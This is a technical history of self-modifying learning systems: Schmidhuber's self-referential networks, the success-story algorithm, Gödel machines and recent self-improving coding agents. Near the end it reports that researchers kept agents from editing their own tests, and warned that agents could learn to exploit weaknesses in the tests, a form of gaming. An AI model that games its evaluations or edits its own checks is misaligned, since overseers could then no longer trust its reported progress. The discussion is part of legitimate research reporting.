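If the slow network has one output for each fast weight, it needs 10,000 outputs to control that layer. Schmidhuber's alternative had one output for each sending unit and one for each receiving unit, and changed each weight by the product of the two corresponding outputs. This takes only 200 outputs, but the 10,000 changes can't be set independently. On Bergner's other task, in which an output had to switch on at the first event B after an event A, the system needed 800 steps with products and 300 with one output per weight.

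The product scheme also became important later because, without the S-shaped function, it does the same arithmetic as a linear Transformer, a simplified form of the transformer, as Irie and colleagues note. In the earlier example of learning from a prompt, a fast weight can add up the products of input and answer as the examples arrive, scaled by 0.1, to reach 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1. Multiplying the new input, 3, by this weight gives a prediction of 3, the same as the attention layer's.

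### Merging the two networks

Only gradient descent can change the slow network's own weights, so once training ends, its way of setting the fast weights is fixed. A third network could set the slow network's weights, but then the third network's weights would be fixed. The hierarchy of levels in the 1987 thesis had the same problem. Schmidhuber solved it by using a single recurrent network in both roles. A report of November 1992 paired this design with a reinforcement-learning method, and three conference papers in 1993 presented an exact gradient method for it.

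A network that rewrites its own weights cannot have a separate output for each one, because every added output brings more weights with it. Ten fully connected units have 100 weights. Adding 90 outputs, so that there is one unit per weight, makes 100 units with 10,000 weights. The network therefore needs a compact way to refer to its weights. Schmidhuber (1993), in *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, gave the fullest account of how a network can do this.

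The first addition is a set of input units that carry the network's own errors. Each one receives the target minus the output from the previous step, or zero if there was no target. Without this information, the network could not compute which weight changes would help.

Next, every connection has a binary address. Eight connections need three digits each, from 000 to 111, and *n* connections need about log₂ *n* digits each.

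To read a weight, the network uses a group of output units whose activations give a connection's address, with one unit for each digit. At the next step, a special input unit receives that connection's weight.

To change a weight, a second group of output units spells out an address and one more output unit, Δ, gives the amount. Every weight then follows the same formula:

$$w(t+1) = w(t) + \Delta(t)\; g\big(\lVert \text{address of } w - \text{address chosen} \rVert^2\big)$$

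The expression inside the brackets is the squared distance between the two addresses, which is the sum of the squared differences between their digits. The function *g* equals 1 when the distance is zero and falls quickly towards zero as the distance grows.

Suppose connection 101 has a weight of 0.3. If the output units give exactly 1, 0, 1 and Δ is 0.35, the weight rises to 0.65 and no other weight changes. Real activations are rarely exact. If the units give 0.9, 0.1 and 1, the distance to address 101 is 0.02 and the distance to the nearest other addresses is 0.82. With *g*(*x*) = *e*^(−10*x*), one possible choice, connection 101 receives 82 per cent of the change and the nearest others receive less than a thousandth of it. Because *g* is smooth, differentiation also gives the effect that a small change in the output units would have had on the result.

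With these parts, the network could run the delta rule on one connection by reading the weight, combining it with the error and the input, and writing the result back. Each input stays in place for several steps to leave time for this. Given enough hidden units and steps, the network could in principle run any weight-change algorithm that a conventional computer with limited memory and time can run. The connections that lead to the address units have addresses too, so changing one of them can affect which weights the network changes later.

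The scheme is slow, however. Changing each of 600 weights once takes at least 600 steps, whereas backpropagation computes all the changes in one backward pass. Schmidhuber wrote that it would be easy to devise versions that change several weights at a time.

### Is there still a fixed outer learner?

The network starts each training sequence with its initial weights and may change any of them during the sequence. When the sequence ends, gradient descent adjusts each initial weight according to how the total error depended on it. The next sequence starts from the adjusted initial weights, and the final weights from the previous one are discarded.

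Training therefore has a fixed outer learner, gradient descent, whose formula stays the same whatever the network discovers. If the network finds a faster way of learning during one sequence, the discovery is lost unless gradient descent happens to change the initial weights so that it appears again. The LSTM of 2001 worked in much the same way. Gradient descent set its weights, and its activity started afresh with each sequence.

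The LSTM's learning algorithm stays fixed during a sequence, while the self-referential network can change its own partway through. A single sequence may contain many tasks, and Schmidhuber hoped that the network would find regularities among their solutions. It could then learn the tenth task differently from the first. If the network kept running after training without restarts, there would no longer be an outer learner, and the initial weights would be the only remaining influence of the one that trained it.

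Schmidhuber acknowledged that part of the system had to stay fixed. There was "no way of making everything adaptive", because something has to favour algorithms that score well, and the system must not be allowed to change that. But he regarded discarding the final weights as a major weakness. He suggested comparing them with the best weights so far after each sequence and keeping them if they did better, so that performance could only improve. That holds only if the comparison is reliable, since weights can score better by luck on one easy sequence. He would have preferred a system that learned by itself to divide a continuous stream of experience into useful training sequences. His success-story algorithm, which he began developing in 1994, does not use restarts.

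### What it cost

To adjust the initial weights, the algorithm has to know how each current weight depends on each initial one. The Montreal group's method required similar sensitivities, but with only seven or 16 parameters. In the self-referential network every initial weight is a parameter, so *n* connections give *n* × *n* sensitivities to store. Updating each of them involves all the digits of an address, so a step takes about *n*² log₂ *n* operations. (Two of the 1993 papers print *n* log *n* in their introductions, but their own derivations end in *n*² log *n*.)

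| Connections | Sensitivities to store | Operations per step | Time per step at 10 million operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 360,000 | 3.3 million | 0.3 seconds |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1.3 billion | 2 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 23 days |

With the binary addresses described above, even a network with one ordinary input, two ordinary outputs and no hidden units has 621 connections. Only three of its 27 units deal with the task. The other 24 carry the errors or read and change the weights.

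The algorithm would have needed a lot of computation even without self-reference. Real-time recurrent learning, the standard exact method for training recurrent networks step by step, already took about *n*² operations per step for a network with *n* connections. Self-reference multiplied that by log₂ *n*, which is about 9 for 600 connections and 20 for a million. Backpropagation through time takes much less computation per step, but it has to store the whole sequence, and Schmidhuber wanted a method whose storage did not grow with the sequence's length.

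### A thought experiment

*An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight Change* (Schmidhuber, 1993) and the paper on the self-referential weight matrix both present the network as a "thought experiment", meant to show that such systems are possible. Schmidhuber left experiments for the future and wrote that they were needed to find out how practical the approach was.

He expected training to be hard because the error would have many local minima. A local minimum is a setting of the weights that no small adjustment can improve, although much better settings exist elsewhere. He attributed this to the complexity of the network's activity, and the address scheme probably made it worse. Suppose the network changes connection 001 when it should change 101. The two addresses are a distance of 1 apart, so with the *g* used above, the correct connection receives about 0.005 per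 cent of the change. Gradient descent then gets almost no signal that a different address would be better. A wider *g* would give a stronger signal, but each change would also alter other weights.

Later in 1993 Schmidhuber published a variant that needs less computation, *Reducing the ratio between learning complexity and number of time-varying variables*. It replaces the addressing of individual weights with the products used in 1991. The network outputs two lists of numbers, and each weight changes by the product of one number from each list. With 100 numbers in each list, a single step can change 10,000 weights.

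According to Schmidhuber, this variant suffered less from local minima, and its learning algorithm needed less computation. He also thought it more biologically plausible, since he knew of no evidence that a brain can address a single synapse. The title refers to the amount of computation that training takes for each quantity the network can vary over time. An ordinary recurrent network with *H* hidden units has about *H* such quantities, its activations, whereas this one has about *H*². In Schmidhuber (2020), *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, he gave this increase as one reason for the change.

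### A version that could be trained

In 2022, Irie and colleagues wrote that there had been few if any practical studies of self-referential networks since the 1990s. Their own version keeps the central idea but changes nearly everything else. A weight matrix *W* multiplies the input *x* and produces four things at once:

$$y,\; k,\; q,\; \beta = Wx$$

Here *y* is the layer's output, and the other three control how the matrix changes itself. The key *k* determines which weights to change, the query *q* determines what to change them towards, and β sets the learning rate. The update is

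$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma(\beta)\,\big(W\phi(q) - W\phi(k)\big) \otimes \phi(k)$$

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, and σ maps β to a value between 0 and 1. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in the first list by every number in the second, which gives one change for each weight.

This is the delta rule with learning rate σ(β), input φ(*k*), target *W*φ(*q*) and current output *W*φ(*k*). In the ordinary delta rule, the input and target come from the examples and the designer picks the learning rate, but here *W* generates all three. In practice, Irie and colleagues used four learning rates, one for each part of the matrix, so the part that produces the learning rates has its own learning rate.

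Suppose the matrix has two columns, φ(*k*) is (1, 0), φ(*q*) is (0, 1) and the learning rate is 0.5. The first column then moves halfway towards the second. A row with weights 0.2 and 0.8 becomes 0.5 and 0.8, and all other rows change in the same step.

As the example suggests, the update can only mix the matrix's columns, so after any number of updates, each column of each part is still a weighted sum of the columns that part started with. The 1993 network could in principle set any weight to any value, whereas in the 2022 version, gradient descent chooses the starting matrix and so also limits what the matrix can become.

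Several changes made the idea trainable. Products replaced addresses, so each step adjusts the whole matrix and gradient descent does not have to find a narrow peak. The delta rule lets a new value overwrite an old one, where addition would sum the two, and φ keeps the repeated updates stable. Irie and colleagues also trained the initial weights by backpropagating through limited time spans, so they did not need the *n*² sensitivities. For a million weights, one update takes about 4 million multiplications, and the backward pass takes a few times as many. The 1993 method would take 20 trillion operations.

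They also made only part of the network self-referential. The new layers replace the attention layers in a transformer, and the surrounding layers have fixed weights. A conventional image-processing network, also with fixed weights, comes first. They wrote special code to run all this on graphics processors. For one task, they trained on 300,000 batches of 128 sequences each.

Ren and colleagues argue that early self-improving systems were held back because they had to search through raw weights or low-level code. The 2022 network also searches through raw weights, but it could be trained. A more manageable way to change weights and a gradient that takes less computation appear to have been enough to make this possible, at least on small tasks.

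### Does rewriting itself help?

The most informative comparison is with DeltaNet, a modern fast-weight system that also uses the delta rule. In DeltaNet, a slow matrix that stays fixed after training controls a separate fast one. If self-reference helps, the self-referential network should outperform DeltaNet.

Irie and colleagues first tested both on learning new categories of image from a few examples. Each network received labelled images from five unfamiliar categories and then had to classify a new image, so guessing would score 20 per cent. The images were either handwritten characters from Omniglot or colour photographs from Mini-ImageNet. In a second test, the images switched from one collection to the other partway through, and the networks had to start learning the new categories without any signal that the task had changed. In a third test, a single network learned six video games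 from ProcGen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically, and then played levels it had not seen.

| Test | Self-referential | DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per category (%) | 97.4 | 97.2 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example (%) | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples (%) | 61.4 | 62.7 |
| Omniglot first (%) | 92.3 | 92.2 |
| then Mini-ImageNet (%) | 53.3 | 50.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet first (%) | 53.5 | 50.7 |
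| then Omniglot (%) | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Games, training levels (normalised score) | 34.6 | 35.0 |
| Games, new levels (normalised score) | 20.0 | 18.6 |

On single tasks the two are about equal, though the self-referential network has fewer weights to train. Some methods designed specifically for learning from few examples did better than both, including HyperTransformer, which reached 67.1 per cent on Mini-ImageNet with five examples.

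Irie and colleagues took the results with the switch as evidence of rapid adaptation. The network did adapt after the switch to Mini-ImageNet, classifying 21 per cent of the first images of each category correctly, 46 per cent of the second and 58 per cent of the tenth. But its lead over DeltaNet on Mini-ImageNet was almost the same when that task came first, so the lead probably had little to do with the switch. On Omniglot the lead did grow when the task came second, but only from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

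The games give clearer evidence that the weight changes were useful. On new levels, the full network scored 20.0, and the same network without self-modification scored 15.3. Resetting the weights every 50 steps cut the score to 16.1, so the network needed changes that lasted longer than 50 steps. On one game, Bigfish, the networks with and without self-modification did about equally well when trained on that game alone, but when they had to learn all six games, the self-modifying network scored 9.0 on new levels and the other scored 4.7. DeltaNet, which also changes weights as it runs, scored 18.6 overall, and the difference between that and 20.0 was within the variation between runs.

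Changing weights while the network runs was useful, but the experiments offer little evidence that a network gains from also changing the weights that control those changes. In the games, the network's learning rates stayed between 0.50 and 0.65, although they could have ranged from 0 to 1. The tasks may have been too short or too simple for learning how to learn to help. Irie and colleagues planned to design tasks that would measure self-improvement directly. They also cautioned that, over a long run, the network's changes to itself are not guaranteed to keep serving its training objective.

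Local minima were still a problem. In the test with the switch, many training runs got stuck on a strategy that ignored most of the feedback. Large batches were crucial. In the few-example tests, some runs stayed at 20 per cent, the level of guessing, throughout.

### Learning without forgetting

A self-modifying network that runs for a long time may overwrite what it learned earlier. Ordinary networks also have this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns task A and then trains only on task B often loses its ability to do task A. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023) trained self-referential networks to avoid this forgetting.

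Their networks read examples of task A, then examples of task B, changing their weights as they went. The outer loop scored them three times, first on A after they had read A, then on B and again on A after they had read both. Without the third score, accuracy on the first task dropped to about 20 per cent, which is chance for five categories. During one training run, the network began to forget the first task just as it became able to learn the second. With the third score included, gradient descent produced a way of learning that preserved the first task.

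They then tested the networks on Split-MNIST, in which a network learns to classify handwritten digits in five stages, with two new digits in each and no return to earlier ones. In the harder version, it must then identify which of the ten digits an image shows. Plain gradient descent scored 19.5 per cent, about what a network would score if it remembered only the last two digits. The self-referential network scored 84.3 per cent and the best competing method scored 79.0. Both had learned how to learn by training on other tasks. Training on all the digits together gives nearly 100 per cent.

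The network had been trained beforehand on Omniglot, whose handwritten characters resemble digits, and this gave it an advantage over plain gradient descent and other hand-designed rules. Its five-point lead over the other method that had such training is therefore the fairer measure. The experiment also does not test whether self-reference is necessary, because the same training objective would in principle work with any network that processes sequences.

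On harder images the approach did much worse than the leading methods. Irie and colleagues added self-referential layers to a large, already trained image-recognition network and kept that network's weights fixed. The system scored 68.3 per cent on a simplified version of one standard test, with five tasks of two categories each. The leading methods, which also start from such networks, scored 83.9 and 86.5 per cent on the full, harder version. Forgetting was not the only difficulty, because the system's accuracy on the fifth task was only 67.6 per cent even when it learned that task alone. Its practice on Omniglot and Mini-ImageNet had not prepared it for these images.

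The group also built a network in which every layer, including those that process the images, could modify itself, but it ran too slowly for experiments. They hoped to find new principles for designing learning algorithms by studying the trained networks, but the weight changes were very hard to interpret. Even their small model contains 128 matrices that change as it reads each example.

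## How can a system tell whether a change to itself was an improvement?

In Schmidhuber's self-referential network of 1993, gradient descent scored each training sequence and then started a new one from the beginning, so the network did not have to judge its own changes. A system that runs continuously has no restarts. In a 1994 report on this problem, Schmidhuber wrote that "life is one-way". If the system's reward rises after it changes itself, the change may be the reason, but the tasks may also have become easier, or an earlier change may have begun to help. To find out, the system would have to repeat the same period without the change, which is impossible.

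A test that looked only at the next few rewards would also discard early changes that help by making later ones possible.

### A policy that can edit itself

Schmidhuber called his approach incremental self-improvement. The learners he built with it were mostly programs, not neural networks. The one in the 1994 report had numbered storage cells, some for data and some for instructions. Each instruction cell had a table of probabilities for the instructions it might hold. To act, the system went from cell to cell, drew an instruction at random according to that cell's table, and carried it out. Together, the tables made up its policy. The probabilities in each table started out equal, so the system behaved randomly at first.

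Most instructions did ordinary things, such as adding two numbers or moving one field north in a maze. Two special instructions raised or lowered a probability in one of the tables. The system therefore occasionally changed its own policy, at first by accident, and some of these changes affected how often and where it made further changes. It had no separate learning algorithm, because it drew the sequences of instructions that altered the tables from the tables themselves.

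A third special instruction ended a batch of changes, and the system tested a batch only once it was complete. Two changes may help only in combination, so testing each one alone could reject both. Every instruction, including this one, kept at least a small minimum probability of being chosen, so the system could not postpone the test forever.

### The rule for keeping a change

Before each change, the system saved the old probabilities on a stack, from which it could remove only the newest entry, and also saved the time and the total reward so far. At each test, it compared the reward per unit of time since its newest batch of changes began with the rate since the previous batch began. If the newer rate was not higher, the system restored the old probabilities, removed the newest batch from the stack and compared the next pair. The rate since the oldest batch began had to be higher than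 the average since the system started running.

This rule became the success-story algorithm. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t*, and the surviving batches began at times *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ, then after every test

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_n)}{t-t_n}$$

Suppose a system has collected 10 units of reward when it makes change A at time 100, and 22 when it makes change B at time 150. At time 200, when the test begins, it has collected 30.

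| Period | Reward | Time | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole life | 30 | 200 | 0.15 |
| Since A | 20 | 100 | 0.20 |
| Since B | 8 | 50 | 0.16 |

The rate since B is higher than the lifetime average but lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It then keeps A, because the rate since A is higher than the lifetime average.

The reward rate for a change counts everything the system earns after it, including reward from later changes that it made possible. This gave Schmidhuber the strategy for global credit assignment that he thought his 1987 thesis had lacked.

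A change that survives one test must also pass every later one. If the system in the example earned nothing after time 200, the rate since A would fall faster than the lifetime rate until both reached 0.10 at time 300. The algorithm would then undo A as well.

Time keeps running while the system computes, edits its tables or restores old ones, so a change that takes long to work out must bring in more reward to be kept. The test lies outside the policy, so the system cannot edit it and can only influence when it takes place.

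### Two experiments in 1994

Schmidhuber first gave the system 30 variables and the task of setting each one to its own number. Every 1,000 time steps, the system received one point for each correct variable, and all the variables were reset to zero. Variable 0 therefore started out correct. With the two probability-changing instructions switched off, the system averaged 1.4 out of a possible 30 points over a billion time steps. With them switched on, it averaged 18.7 points over its whole life and 23.7 at the end. By then its stack held only 185 changes.

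In the second experiment, the system had to walk from one point to another in a nine-by-six grid with seven obstacles. A trip took 12,637 time steps on average without self-modification, but self-modification reduced the average to 79.7 after a billion steps.

Progress came in bursts. On the grid, the system once went 5.28 million steps without a new record, longer than its entire learning time until then. It then broke its record six times within about 2.4 million steps and cut its fastest trip from 83 steps to 32. Some of the surviving changes raised or lowered the probability of making further changes. At one point in the writing task, five of the 167 entries on the stack did this, counting only one of the two special instructions.

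The comparison with and without self-modification shows only that the method learns, because the system could not learn at all with those two instructions off. To show that it also learned how to learn, Schmidhuber would have needed to compare it with a system that could change its policy but not the way it changed that policy. He reported no such comparison and described the experiments as illustrations.

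### Mazes and functions in 1997

Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering ran harder tests in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (1997). They began with Levin search, a 1973 method that tries out programs and gives each one running time in proportion to its probability.

The first maze had 952 free fields. The agent could tell only whether the fields ahead of it and to its left and right were free, so many places looked the same to it. Levin search found a shortest path of 127 steps after 97.4 million steps of searching. Two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, failed to solve the maze within a billion steps with similarly limited information. A third version, which always knew its exact position, needed about 695,000 steps. This maze tested only the search, because there was no second problem to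 carry anything over to.

The second maze had seven goals at increasing distances. The agent had to find the nearest four for the first ten rounds, and the researchers added another goal after every ten rounds. An adaptive version of Levin search raised the probability of each instruction in a successful program, so that it would try similar programs sooner. The researchers ran it with and without the success-story algorithm, which undid these increases if the agent did not earn reward faster afterwards.

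| Method | Steps in the first round with each set of goals, total | Steps in all 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Levin search | 39.4 million | not reported |
| Adaptive Levin search | 980,000 | 1.82 million |
| Adaptive Levin search with success-story algorithm | 671,000 | 873,000 |

Most of the gain came from reusing successful instructions, which cut the first-round total by a factor of 40. The success-story algorithm then halved the work over the whole run. The run ended with 63 changes in effect, compared with 996 without the algorithm.

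The improvement at goals 5 and 6 shows how undoing changes could help. The shortest program for goal 5 ended with a rotation, and after finding it, the agent was unlikely to try a jump instruction in that position. The best program for goal 6 needed a jump there. While the agent searched without success, its reward per unit of time dropped, so the algorithm undid some of the recent increases in instruction probabilities. This made the jump more likely again, and the agent found goal 6 sooner.

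The researchers tried every learning rate from 0.01 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01, and the table shows each method's results at its best rate. With the success-story algorithm, the system solved all the tasks in acceptable time at every rate, while only small rates worked without it. For someone who doesn't know the right rate in advance, this robustness probably matters more than the factor of two.

The formula for raising probabilities never changed in these mazes, so the success-story algorithm was applied to an ordinary learning method. The third experiment again used a system that edited its own policy. It had to compute five functions of random numbers: *x* + *y*, then *x* + *y* − *z*, then the square, fourth power and eighth power of *x* + *y* − *z*. As the system earned reward faster, harder functions gradually replaced easier ones.

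After about 100 million trials, the system could compute the eighth power almost perfectly. Schmidhuber and colleagues estimated that random search would need about 10¹⁷ trials. The system made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which about 200 remained at the end. It soon learned to change itself much more often, and it made fewer changes when little was left to learn.

That pattern is the best evidence in the paper that the system adjusted its own way of learning. The comparison with random search is less informative, because the order of the tasks accounts for much of the system's advantage. Each function takes just one more instruction than the one before, so a learner that keeps its earlier solution needs only a short search. The researchers did not run a simpler learner on the same sequence of tasks.

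They also described a task for two agents in a space of 600 by 500 pixels. One agent had to find a key and open a door for the other, which then had to find a second key and open the way to the goal. Over 130,000 trials, the average trial length fell to a sixtieth of its initial value, averaged across four simulations. Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task.

### Luck and changing circumstances

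The success-story rule guarantees only that the system has earned reward faster since each surviving change than since the previous surviving one, and the change may not be the reason.

Suppose a system earns 0.12 units per step on average but has bad luck in its first 100 steps and collects only 10 units. It then makes a change that has no effect. Its later rate settles near 0.12, above the earlier 0.10, so the system will probably keep the useless change. Running longer doesn't correct the mistake, because the system never remeasures its rate without the change. An experimenter who ran many copies of the system, half of them without the change, would soon find that the change made no difference.

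Harmful changes can survive too. If change A cuts the rate from 0.10 to 0.08 and change B soon raises it to 0.30, the rate since A ends up well above 0.10. The algorithm keeps both changes, although the system would do better with B alone, and it cannot remove A without first removing B. Schmidhuber accepted that a change might look useful by chance, but he replied that a useless or harmful change would typically survive only because later good changes more than made up for it, and that the system could still reverse it with a new change.

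A changing environment causes a different problem. Almost any change will seem to have worked if rewards become easier to get, but if they become scarce, the algorithm will undo good changes along with bad ones. In the earlier example, it would undo A at time 300 even if A was excellent and the rewards had run out. Schmidhuber argued in defence that the system cannot tell whether its reward fell because the task changed or because its own earlier actions had delayed effects. He expected it to undo the newest changes first and stop when the remaining ones suited both the old and the new task.

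This worked in the maze with seven goals, where old knowledge remained partly useful. According to the 1997 paper, the algorithm makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. The algorithm also doesn't guarantee how fast a system will improve, and a system with no surviving changes still satisfies the rule.

### Proof instead of statistics

Schmidhuber wanted a stronger justification for a change than rising reward. His *Gödel Machines* (2003) described a system that changes itself only after proving that the change is worth making. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves.

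The machine's initial program has one part that deals with the environment, using any known method, and another that searches for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program itself, whatever is known about the environment, and the goal, such as the expected reward over the rest of the machine's life. The proof searcher runs programs that write proofs, giving each one time in proportion to its probability, as in Levin search. It looks for a theorem that running a particular rewrite now has a higher expected value than leaving the program as it is. Once it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

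Leaving the program as it is includes the option of finding a better rewrite later. Suppose the current program would earn 100 if it never changed, and 105 after a certain rewrite. If the machine could expect to earn 110 by waiting for a better rewrite, the value of leaving the program alone is 110, and no proof in favour of the first rewrite exists. It follows that any rewrite the machine carries out is better than waiting for the proof searcher to find another, which is Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem. The proof that justifies a rewrite also takes into account its effect on all later rewrites, so no separate higher level of learning has to approve it.

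A proof can show that a change is an improvement before the machine makes it, whereas the success-story algorithm has to try the change and wait to see whether it helps. The machine therefore doesn't spend part of its single lifetime trying a bad change, and a run of good luck cannot mislead it. But if the axioms misdescribe the environment, a change with a valid proof can still do harm.

The search for proofs can take an extremely long time. Its running time has the best possible order of growth, but that measure leaves out a constant factor equal to 1 divided by the probability of the successful program. If that program consists of 20 instructions, each one of ten equally likely choices, the factor is 10²⁰. At a billion steps a second, 10²⁰ steps take more than 3,000 years, and the search would take even longer because the program needs more than one step to run. The machine could in principle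 speed up its search, but only after it had found the first useful proof.

Many good changes also have no proof that a system could practically find. Schmidhuber's example, a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, may be easy to prove worthwhile. It is much harder to prove that a new tool will help a program write better code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, pointed out that such a tool's effect depends on the task and on how the language model was trained, and that a testing tool made for one setup may confuse the model in another. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), there was no feasible version of the Gödel machine until powerful language-model agents arrived.

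### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent reads the records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its program to make a new version, which then attempts a set of programming tasks. Different versions can attempt the same tasks because software, unlike the learner of 1994, can restart.

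The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. For each new attempt it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants but giving every version some chance of being picked. After 80 attempts, the best version solved 50 per cent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test drawn from open-source Python projects, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

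To save money, the researchers tested weak versions on only ten tasks and the most promising ones on up to 200. The SWE-bench gain is much too large to be luck, because chance typically moves a score near 50 per cent by about 3.5 points on 200 tasks. But choosing the best of many noisy scores still exaggerates progress. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, the best version scored 38 per cent, more than seven points higher than on the full set, whereas the first agent scored about the same on both.

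The researchers also ran the control that the 1994 experiments lacked. In one version of the system, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements in new agents did not help produce further ones, and progress soon levelled off. Another version kept only the latest working agent and also did worse, because one bad change hampered everything after it. The archive avoids this problem. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored lower than their parents, and a rule that undid every change that lowered the score would have removed both.

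The improvements carried over to other language models. The researchers ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19 per cent and the best agent scored 59.5 per cent. The machine edited only the program around the language model, such as its editing tools and its way of choosing between several attempts. It never retrained a language model, a step that would bring it closer to AI doing AI research. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

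### Judging the ability to improve

The Darwin Gödel Machine scores agents on programming because an agent improves itself by editing its own code. A better programmer should be better at improving itself, but an agent with a high score may produce poor successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology published in 2025, judges an agent by the performance of all its descendants. This resembles the success-story algorithm, which credits a change with the reward that later changes bring. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the group proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this measure exactly could simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, a system has to estimate the measure from a limited number of descendants.

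Outside programming, skill at a task and skill at self-improvement can differ even more. An agent that gets better at judging research papers does not necessarily get better at editing its own code. The original Darwin Gödel Machine also used a fixed, handwritten procedure to decide what to improve next. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this procedure part of the program that the agent can edit.

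They tested their system on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for training a simulated robot.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0 | 0.06 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. The differences between the last two rows are not statistically significant, so the new system did about as well as one that people had adapted to each task. On Polyglot, its score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about as much as the original machine's did.

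The team then directly measured the ability to improve. They froze the part of the program that makes changes and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better agent for an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original version achieved no gain. A version that had developed on papers and robots gained 0.63, or 0.62 when the researchers transferred it without the rest of the program. Transferring only the part that solves tasks gave a gain of 0.10.

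Part of what carried over was a way of tracking progress. In one run, the system wrote code that compared its average score over the last five versions with its average over the five before, a check similar to the success-story test but cruder. The system also kept notes, including one that a recent change had made it accept far too many papers.

The head start mattered less in longer runs. When Zhang and colleagues let every part of the program change for 200 attempts, agents with earlier experience reached 0.64 on the grading task and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers do not claim that improvement was accelerating or unlimited.

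In the main experiments, partly for safety, the researchers did not let the agents edit the tests or the rule for choosing parents. They also hid the final test tasks from the agents. They warned that an agent could still learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests used during the search.

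## What technical obstacles stopped the early work?

Schmidhuber's self-modifying system of 1994 ran for a billion time steps to learn a short walk across a grid of 54 fields. Other researchers also worked on tiny problems, and hardly any moved on to larger ones. Computing was expensive, and gradients became unreliable over long training runs. Learned rules were fitted to the small tasks they were trained on, while backpropagation already trained networks well. Some of the boldest designs had not been implemented. Since 2018, researchers with far more computing power have run into several of the same problems, and their results help to show how much each problem depended on the hardware.

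### What it costs to judge a rule

Ordinary training improves a network's weights a little with every example or small batch. An outer loop that adjusts the learning rule can evaluate a rule only after a network has trained with it, so each adjustment usually takes one training run per task. If a network takes an hour to train on a workstation, testing a rule on 20 tasks takes 20 hours, and 1,000 adjustments take 20,000 hours, or more than two years. Even then, the final rule may be no better than the one the designer would have used without the search.

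A workstation of the early 1990s managed perhaps 10 million arithmetic operations a second. A graphics processor of 2020 managed more than 10 trillion, about a million times as many, provided the work could be split into many identical parts. In 2020, Schmidhuber gave a more cautious estimate, that computing had been 100,000 times more expensive when he ran his experiments with self-modifying programs. A tenfold improvement every five years for 25 years gives the same factor. With computing 100,000 times cheaper, the two-year search takes 12 minutes.

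Limited memory was another obstacle. Backpropagating through a training run normally requires storing the network's weights from every step. A network with 10,000 weights that trains for 1,000 steps produces 10 million numbers, or about 40 megabytes, which would have filled the memory of many workstations of the time.

The early researchers' choices are consistent with a shortage of computing power. Chalmers, whose search could train 800,000 networks in one run, kept them tiny partly to save computation. But experiments with recurrent networks in 2001 suggest that computing power was not the only obstacle. The LSTM learned to learn on the hardware of its day, while plain recurrent networks failed on the same kind of task even with longer training.

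### A long product of factors

In a recurrent network, the state at each step depends on the state before it. To find out how a change at the beginning affects the end, the chain rule multiplies the effects of all the steps in between:

$$\frac{ds_T}{ds_0} = \frac{ds_T}{ds_{T-1}} \times \frac{ds_{T-1}}{ds_{T-2}} \times \dots \times \frac{ds_1}{ds_0}$$

If every factor is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, and the gradient vanishes. If every factor is 1.1, the product is about 14,000, and the gradient explodes. The gradient stays usable only if the factors are very close to 1. Factors of 0.99 give a product of 0.37, and factors of 1.01 give 2.7.

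Hochreiter's German diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* (1991), analysed how the error signal decays as it travels back through a recurrent network. Schmidhuber supervised the thesis, so the Munich group knew about the problem more than a year before he proposed training a self-referential network by gradient descent.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that the problem comes partly from storing information reliably. They wanted a system that could store information for any length of time, resist noise and learn in a reasonable time. They proved that if a network stores information by settling into stable states that resist noise, its gradients shrink exponentially as they are carried back through time, so gradient descent cannot train it efficiently.

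Their test case was a single neuron that feeds its output back to itself:

$$x_t = \tanh(w\,x_{t-1} + h_t)$$

Here *h* is the input, *w* is the weight of the feedback loop, and tanh keeps the output between −1 and 1. If *w* is greater than 1, the neuron has one positive and one negative resting value, so the sign of its value can store one bit.

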